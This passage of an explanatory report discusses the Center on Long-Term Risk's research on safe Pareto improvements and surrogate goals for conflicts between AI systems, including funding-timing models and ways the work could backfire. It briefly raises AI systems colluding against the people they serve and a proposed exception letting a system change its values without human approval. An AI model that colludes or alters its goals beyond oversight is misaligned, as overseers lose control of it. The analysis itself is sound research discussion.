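DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild conditions on the players' beliefs, each player prefers to use renegotiation, even without being told to coordinate. Each also prefers to accept any fallback that gives it at least the lowest payoff it could get in an efficient outcome, meaning one where no player can do better without another doing worse. For the two assistants who can't agree on a meeting time, that payoff is 1 each, compared with 0 if they miss the meeting.

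This is no better than giving in completely, but much better than a war. It also suggests that rational agents don't need a charity to teach them SPIs. In *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, a plainer account of the result, the main condition is that the agents are "sufficiently transparent to each other".

CLR doubts that this condition and the others will always hold. An agent has to verify what its rival would have done in other circumstances, not just what it is doing now. Otherwise A can't tell whether B would have demanded 80% anyway or raised its demand because it expected a milder outcome if bargaining failed. The theorem also assumes that A doesn't expect rivals who refuse to join an SPI to bargain harder against those who have joined. A rival might do that if it reacts to a crude label like "uses SPIs" instead of examining A's program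 in detail.

An agent that expects an SPI to make conflict less harmful may demand more, much as Kovařík's merchants would send out more stubborn caravans. Its counterpart will foresee this and refuse to join the SPI without some assurance. CLR distinguishes two kinds of assurance. *Participation independence* means an agent makes the same demands whether or not the other side joins the SPI. *Foreknowledge independence* means its demands are the same as if it had known from the beginning that the other side would not join.

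Suppose an agent demands 60% whether or not its rival joins, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known in advance that the rival would stay out. This agent has participation independence but lacks foreknowledge independence. If the rival stays out, the agent's higher demand makes a real fight more likely. Researchers haven't settled which kind of independence a rival would insist on.

Oesterheld has identified another gap in the theory. Even if an SPI is better for everyone than their default way of bargaining, a rational agent might prefer a third option, such as committing to ignore threats altogether. So an agent can understand SPIs well and still decline to use them, and it might be right to do so.

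### Why surrogate goals should be "counterfactual"

At the end of 2023 Clifton wrote that CLR had been looking for ways to implement surrogate goals that would be both "credible" and "counterfactual", meaning that AI systems wouldn't adopt them by default. Finding one with both properties is hard. If a future AI system can easily convince threateners that it has a surrogate goal, it will probably adopt one without help, and today's researchers add nothing. If it can't convince them, researchers would make a difference by solving that problem, but it may be unsolvable. Their best opportunity is to find a method that people can set up now but that AI systems couldn't easily set up later.

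Timing could provide such an opportunity. CLR's agenda raises the possibility that surrogate goals work only if an agent adopts them before it makes any other commitments about bargaining. If an agent adopts the goal first, it dislikes threats aimed at that goal, so it has a reason not to make reckless demands. If it decides on its demands first, it can demand as much as it likes, knowing that it will soon stop caring about the threats in the way it does now. Oesterheld has a similar worry about people. Suppose that somebody plans to have an AI system manage their affairs in twenty years and, knowing it will have a surrogate goal, makes many decisions differently until then. A rival could fairly complain that the bargaining had changed long before the AI system existed. The system could not undo those decisions, however intelligent it was.

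A decision that developers make for good reasons could take away an option that an AI system would otherwise have used. CLR calls this danger "lock-out". For instance, developers might forbid a system to change its values without human approval, which is a sensible precaution against misalignment. But if a war between AI systems killed everyone, no human would be left to approve a surrogate goal. CLR suggests an exception for surrogate goals when it is impossible to ask a human. The scenario is extreme, and a company might reasonably worry about writing any exception to such a rule.

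SPIs might also arrive too late, after the first serious conflicts. CLR emphasises this risk less because a company will more readily agree to keep the option of using SPIs open than to prioritise them.

Even Oesterheld has expressed some sympathy for the more sceptical view that people should mainly try to solve the basic problems of decision theory and game theory for AI. On this view, if they succeed, AI systems will use SPIs or something better, however well people understand SPIs, and if they fail, knowing about SPIs won't save anyone. CLR's agenda partly supports this focus on foundations. An AI system's attitudes to decision theory don't necessarily correct themselves, so early systems could pass on mistaken ones that shape how later systems bargain. That is a reason to work on these questions before the systems become powerful, but not to work on SPIs in particular.

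The objection therefore seems right about much of the theory. Fully capable agents that can inspect each other would probably rediscover whatever CLR has proved about bargaining. The case for acting now is stronger for earlier choices, such as how developers train a system, what they forbid it to do and what it can commit to before anyone has thought about the consequences.

### What present systems can tell us

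In principle, experiments could show whether AI systems make rash commitments. CLR plans to look for models that recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer ones, wrongly explain why a rival would refuse an SPI, or make high-stakes decisions without gathering relevant information when they have the time and tools to do so. The tests would begin with ordinary chats and move on to negotiations between agents that delegate to other agents. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) sets out a workflow for the early tests and gives a rough sense of which mistakes are unambiguously bad.

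CLR doesn't expect dramatic results. Clear failures will plausibly appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and it is uncertain how much we could learn from them about later systems. Clifton had the same doubt in 2023, and proposed studying the models available then partly for practice.

If a model misunderstands SPIs today, that is probably because it has read little about them, and a later model may have read more and reason better. The same doubt applies to good behaviour. A model may negotiate sensibly in a test because little was at stake or because it couldn't make binding commitments. Anthropic's newest model in the turf-war experiment reached far more truces than older ones, which is slight evidence that advanced systems would avoid conflict without this work, but those agents could break a truce at any time.

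Comparing several generations of models would be more informative than any single result. If rash commitments become rarer as models' general reasoning improves, the models are probably solving the problem without CLR's help. If models learn to explain SPIs correctly but still make commitments that rule them out, the cause is more likely something in their training, and greater intelligence may not remove it. Even then, giving bad advice in a chat is very different from controlling an army or a payment system.

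Developers' rules for their models may be a better guide to how advanced AI systems will act than the behaviour of current models. A company that tells today's models never to change their goals could well keep that rule for their successors.

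## How do researchers weigh small uptake now against influence on later systems?

The rules that developers write for today's models could still govern much more powerful ones, so the best time to advise a company about bargaining may be years before it wants the advice. Researchers who work that early will see little uptake. They justify the work by its possible influence on later systems, but the same argument could be used to excuse almost any lack of results, so its details matter.

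### Why start before companies ask

*The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, by Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, gives a general argument that in many situations an action's effect on the long-run future is its most important feature. It reasons that a huge number of people could live in the ages to come, that all the consequences of our actions matter, and that it makes no moral difference when they happen. On this view, slightly lowering the chance of a catastrophe that ruins the whole future could be worth more than a large benefit now. In its 2022 appeal for donations, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) cited this view, combined with an ethics focused on suffering, as one reason to support its work. People can worry about AI conflict without accepting this view, though, since a war between powerful AI systems could kill people who are alive today.

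CLR also told donors that other people who care about the long term or AI safety neglect s-risks. In a small field, the first researchers can take the most promising questions, so each may achieve more than a newcomer to a crowded field would. But a field can be small because people looked at the problem and decided it was hopeless or would solve itself.

Some work has to be finished before anyone needs it. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that detailed plans based on ready-to-use techniques look most valuable if advanced AI arrives soon. It also argues that work with later benefits can't always be postponed without loss. Research on safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) needs both kinds of preparation. The theory takes years, but a company whose agents have just caused trouble will want something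 it can use within weeks, and CLR has no finished proposal to offer.

### A model of when to spend

In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (2022), Tristan Cook, who now runs CLR, and Guillaume Corlouer model how early a single funder, holding all the money set aside for AI risk, should spend it. Each year the funder can spend on research, spend on influence over how companies develop AI, or save and earn interest. Research and influence together make up "preparedness". The chance that AGI goes well rises with preparedness, slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. The funder chooses the schedule that gives the best chance of success, averaged over the dates when AGI might arrive. Users of the model can define success as they like, for example as avoiding s-risks caused by AI.

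With Cook's guesses filled in, the two stocks change each year like this, where *x* is the year's spending on the stock in question:

- Research: *x*^0.3 − 0.03*R*
- Influence: *c* · *x*^0.2 · *I*^0.3 − 0.25*I*

*R* and *I* are the amounts of research and influence already built up, and *c* falls as more groups compete for developers' attention. The small exponents on *x* mean that returns diminish quickly, so doubling spending on research adds only 23% to the year's new research. The subtracted terms are losses, which halve research in about 23 years and influence in about 2.8 years. Influence fades faster because the companies a funder has influenced may fall behind others.

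These guesses imply that, without further effort, only about 37% of any influence CLR had in 2022 would remain four years later, compared with almost 90% of its research. A good theorem should keep its value better than a good contact at an AI company. But waiting also has a drawback, because influence gets more expensive. Cook guessed that a dollar in 2022 bought 60% as much influence as in 2015, and that it would eventually buy only 2% as much.

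Cook and Corlouer found that the best rate of spending over the following decade ranged from about 5% to about 35% of capital a year, depending on how soon AGI would arrive and how hard it would be to make safe. The community was then spending at most 3%. For a problem of medium difficulty, moving the median arrival date from 2040 to 2030 raised the best rate from about 12% to about 30%. The forecasting site Metaculus had a median of 2040 when they wrote, and by July 2026 it listed October 2032 for the first general AI system.

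They also modelled a "fire alarm", in which the funder learns exactly when AGI will arrive. If the funder could then spend 10% of its money over six months, the overall chance of success was 36% higher than without an alarm. With a year's warning and 20% of the money, it was 56% higher. They took this as a reason to have a plan ready for the final period. The result also supports doing research on AI conflict early, because researchers can't develop a mature theory of bargaining in six months, however much money they have.

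The figures are shaky. Cook reported thinking about each input for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more". The 90% range for the half-life of influence runs from under three months to more than four years. Over half of the fortune that Cook attributed to the effective altruism movement belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX collapsed within weeks. A reader commenting on *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* on the EA Forum was puzzled that the heaviest spending came after the most likely date for AGI, and wondered whether this was a "reductio against the model". Another forum post, *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, describes a different model, which its author admits isn't correct, in which the best spending rate never exceeds 5% a year, even with AGI arriving soon.

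Two simplifications matter more for AI conflict. The first is how the model handles research by people outside the funder's control, which Cook and Corlouer think is its biggest weakness. If outsiders do little, the model can leave them out, and if they do a lot, the funder's schedule hardly matters. The model therefore can't show whether others would have done the work anyway. The second is the S-shaped curve. When the funder has only a tenth of the assumed money, the best plan is to save until it can reach the steep part of the curve. If AI conflict has a curve of its own, the field may still be on the flat beginning. Little visible effect would then be normal, but a little more work would also achieve little.

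The model also leaves out harm, since it assumes that spending can make the funder less prepared only by using up money. Cook and Corlouer acknowledged that spending heavily on AI safety might draw attention to AI and speed up its development, though they expected this to matter little overall. For conflict-reduction work, accounting for possible harm can completely change the answer.

### A worked example

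The numbers in this example are invented to show how the parts of the argument fit together. They are not estimates of what CLR or the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) has achieved.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *s* | Chance of a confrontation between AI systems that could turn into a catastrophic conflict | 0.1 |
| *r* | Chance that the work reaches the developers | 0.05 |
| *c* | Chance that nothing equivalent would have reached them otherwise | 0.5 |
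| *d* | Chance that the systems would not avoid conflict unaided | 0.5 |
| *g* | Share of those conflicts that the work averts | 0.2 |
| *b* | Added chance of a conflict because the work backfires | 0.05 |

The net gain is *s* · *r* · *c* · (*d* · *g* − *b*). Suppose that 50 of 100 confrontations would turn into conflicts without the work. The work prevents a fifth of those, or 10, but causes 5 new ones, so 45 remain. This improvement counts only if the work reaches the developers and nothing equivalent would have, which has a chance of 0.05 × 0.5, or one in 40. The net gain is therefore 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.5 × (0.1 − 0.05) = 0.000125, or one chance in 8,000 of preventing a catastrophe.

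A one in 8,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe that would kill all of the roughly eight billion people alive is equivalent to saving a million lives on average. Even if *s* and *r* were each ten times smaller and *c* five times smaller, the figure would be 2,000 lives. This is why supporters can accept that the work will probably achieve nothing and still think it worthwhile.

Doubts about *b* are more serious. When *b* is 0.1, the work causes as many conflicts as it averts, and above that it does harm. CLR's researchers think AI systems will probably be good at avoiding conflict by themselves, which would put *d* below one half and lower this threshold. If *d* were 0.2, the work would avert only 4 conflicts in every 100 confrontations, and a backfire rate of 0.05 would make it harmful.

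More uptake doesn't fix this, as the results for different values of *r* and *b* show:

| | *r* = 0.05 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| *b* = 0.05 | 0.000125 gain | 0.00125 gain |
| *b* = 0.1 | No effect | No effect |
| *b* = 0.15 | 0.000125 loss | 0.00125 loss |

Multiplying a proposal's uptake by ten multiplies its effect by ten, whether the effect is good or bad. A charity that doesn't yet know whether its proposal would backfire therefore has good reason not to push for wide adoption, and low uptake in the meantime is partly a safeguard.

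### Strategic readiness

In its plans for 2025, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) described its research programme on strategic readiness as understanding when and how interventions "robustly reduce s-risk". Staff expected to forecast near-term AI progress, work through scenarios and model the effects of interventions. CLR had already faced this problem in 2021, when it judged its more direct ideas not yet robust enough to try.

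According to the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR)'s *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025*, staff developed frameworks for these decisions and used them mainly to support the research on personas and SPIs. For 2026 they planned to identify the conditions under which it would be safe to put that research into practice, analyse how it could backfire, and watch for developments that would signal it was time to act. They hoped to hire one researcher for this. CLR's description of its research in the first half of 2026 listed two streams, personas and SPIs, and didn't mention strategic readiness. Staff may have folded it into the SPI work, since much of the April SPI agenda concerns the same questions. No public list of the signals has turned up, so outsiders can't check whether CLR is waiting for anything specific.

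The part that CLR has published is a short memo, DiGiovanni's *Outcome robustness and implementation robustness*, which credits the framework to a colleague, Anni Leskelä. The framework gives two conditions, and a plan can go wrong by failing either. A plan has outcome robustness if the change it aims for would be good. It has implementation robustness if it brings about that change without side effects that outweigh the benefit. For example, work on AI safety might make companies complacent and so increase the risk that AI disempowers people. Or it might reduce that risk but increase the risk of extinction from something else, such as a war between great powers with new weapons.

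Conflict-reduction work can fail in the same ways. Fewer conflicts between AI systems would usually be good, but systems that cooperate well may also collude more easily against the people they serve. Most of the backfires that CLR's researchers discuss are implementation failures.

### How the work could backfire

An effort to prevent conflict can make agents demand more, so their demands clash more often, or demand less, so others exploit them. The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that SPIs avoid both dangers, other things being equal, because each side bargains as it would have anyway. This no longer holds if the prospect of a milder conflict makes agents bargain harder, as in Kovařík's example of the stubborn caravans.

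Details of the design can also cause harm. CLR credits Lukas Finnveden with noticing a problem in a program that DiGiovanni and colleagues published in 2024. The program offers a tolerable fallback to any agent running a certain broad class of programs, so a rival risks little by renegotiating more aggressively. CLR thinks it can fix this by making the offer conditional, but hasn't yet confirmed this formally. A company that had built the published version would have given other agents a reason to exploit it.

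The Center on Long-Term Risk pointed out in an early blog post that a surrogate goal can also weaken the target's bargaining position. This happens when the target isn't sure how tempting each threat is and makes threats against the surrogate goal more attractive, to be surer that they replace threats against what it really values.

Efforts to promote SPIs can also undermine them. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) worries that training models not to rule out SPIs by accident could make them delay commitments too long, including commitments that would have supported SPIs. If other parties are less willing to agree to an SPI once someone has committed, the delay could rule SPIs out. To limit this risk, CLR tests for clear reasoning mistakes and doesn't try to change how models bargain in general. For now, it wants companies to keep the option of SPIs open where that takes little effort, without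 making far-reaching changes to training. It also plans to use its benchmark of SPI research skills internally and not offer it to companies as a training target, because better conceptual reasoning could be useful for other purposes.

DiGiovanni's example of complacency suggests another way the benefit of adoption could be lost. A company that believes its agents handle threats safely may send them into more dangerous negotiations. In the worked example, adoption reduces conflicts from 50 to 45 in every 100 confrontations. If it also made confrontations about 11% more common, the total number of conflicts would be about the same as before.

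Unlike these routes, publicity can do harm even if no developer adopts anything. The Center on Long-Term Risk reported in 2022 that it had limited outreach out of caution, and staff expected the community to go on growing slowly unless they reached more people. Cook also planned to model the spread of information hazards, meaning true information that can cause harm. The caution is reasonable because, on the invented numbers, the work's gain would disappear if publicity gave people ideas that made a conflict more likely in just one confrontation out of 800.

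### Tiny probabilities and distant results

The worked example shows how easy it is to make this kind of work look valuable. Masrani's *against longtermism* (2020) objected that longtermists could justify withdrawing money from any charity by "fiddling with the numbers". The example is open to this objection because the gain still came to 2,000 lives after being cut by a factor of 500, and adding trillions of future people could make every ordinary charity look trivial.

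A supporter can rightly reply that one in 8,000 isn't an absurdly small chance, and that people sensibly buy insurance against rarer events. The bigger problem is that nobody has measured any of the six numbers, so the total is worth very little. The formula is more useful for showing which doubts matter. An error in *r* changes the size of the result, but an error in *b* can reverse its sign, and researchers can learn something about *b* without knowing how many people will live in the distant future.

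Another sceptical post, *Strong Longtermism, Irrefutability, and Moral Progress*, accepts the common objection that we can't reliably influence the far future, but argues that it is much too lenient because it leaves longtermism intact as an ideal. Irrefutability is a fair complaint about charities too. If a charity can always say that its results aren't due yet, no evidence could ever show that its work failed.

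This complaint is weaker for AI conflict than for longtermism in general, because advanced AI may arrive within years and CLR itself argues that the important choices will come early. The work's supporters can't argue that early choices are urgent and then ask for patience once those choices have been made. If companies write their rules on commitments and changes of goals without any influence from the work, and CLR can't name a later opportunity, the supporters will have lost most of their case.

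### When nobody knows the sign

The most radical doubt comes from a CLR researcher. In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, DiGiovanni (2025) argues that we can't even conceive of many of the futures our actions might affect. This is worse than ordinary uncertainty, in which we know the possibilities and can give them rough probabilities. The unknown possibilities might decide whether an action does more good than harm, and DiGiovanni doesn't trust our intuitions to account for them precisely enough. He concludes that someone who cares impartially about all the consequences can't say which strategy has the higher expected value.

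We can't assume that the unknown benefits and harms cancel out without a reason to think so. We may have some reasons to suspect that the harms outweigh the benefits and others to suspect the opposite, with no sensible way to weigh them. In the worked example, suppose that *d* · *g* could be anything from 0.02 to 0.2 and *b* anything from 0.01 to 0.15. The result could then be anything from a loss of 0.000325 to a gain of 0.000475. The middle of that range is a small gain, but it can't guide us if we have no reason to favour it. A little more evidence might narrow the range and still leave both a loss and a gain possible.

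DiGiovanni also leads CLR's work on SPIs, so he clearly doesn't think the argument rules out all action. His memo suggests one way to hold both views, by looking for plans whose benefits don't depend on the factors that are hardest to estimate. SPIs are meant to be such a plan. But the agenda for that work still relies on the usual reasoning that the stakes are large, so making SPIs more likely "seems promising overall". The unawareness argument is about flaws and side effects that nobody has noticed yet, and Finnveden's discovery shows that a program designed to be safe for everyone can have an unexpected flaw.

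In *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni later restated the argument as three premises, so that critics could say which one they reject. *A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument* disputes the standard for preferring one action to another, which is that we must in some sense expect an ideal evaluator, able to add up all the consequences, to prefer that action too. It argues that we can sometimes work out indirectly what a better-informed evaluator would conclude, without adding up the consequences ourselves. A defender of SPIs could say that such an evaluator would usually approve a change that leaves every party better off. That is a decent reason, but it covers only the parties to the bargain and assumes that the change works as intended.

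The argument is also a weaker objection to conflict-reduction work than it may seem. It applies equally to other attempts to improve the long-term future, and it doesn't show that the work is harmful. A donor who wants to protect people over the next thirty years faces fewer unknowns and can still compare the work's likely benefits with its likely harms. A charity mainly concerned with suffering on an astronomical scale has a much harder time answering the argument.

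### Results that would count against the work

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) has said which results would change its plans for SPIs. If tests on current models are less informative than it hopes, it will concentrate on theory and on preparing AI systems to help with the research. It also plans a checklist of things that could rule out SPIs later, for companies and AI systems to consult. It may drop the checklist if the main danger turns out to be commitment races, or mistakes that people and AI systems would avoid if they knew about SPIs. These rules are sensible, but they only move effort between parts of the SPI programme, and none would lead CLR to give up on SPIs.

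The results of a direct test of backfire could count against the whole programme. CLR already plans to test whether giving models written material about SPIs improves their behaviour. Its planned tests of negotiating agents could also measure how much the agents demand. Suppose a model asks for half of a disputed resource when it knows nothing about SPIs, but 60% once it expects a failed negotiation to do little damage. If several models did this against opponents that don't use SPIs, that would be evidence that *b* is large, and better scores on a test of understanding SPIs would not make up for it.

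Other results would make the benefit smaller without making it a harm. If models stopped making rash commitments as they became more capable, *d* would fall. If an agent treated real and surrogate threats alike in a test but not when large sums were at stake, *g* would fall. CLR plans to write a pitch for technical staff at AI companies, and if they read it and still saw no reason to act, that would be evidence for a low *r*. Until CLR finishes the pitch, their silence is very little evidence about *r*. If a company worked out its own policy on threats without drawing on any of this research, *c* would fall, and people would be safer for reasons unrelated to CLR or CAIF.
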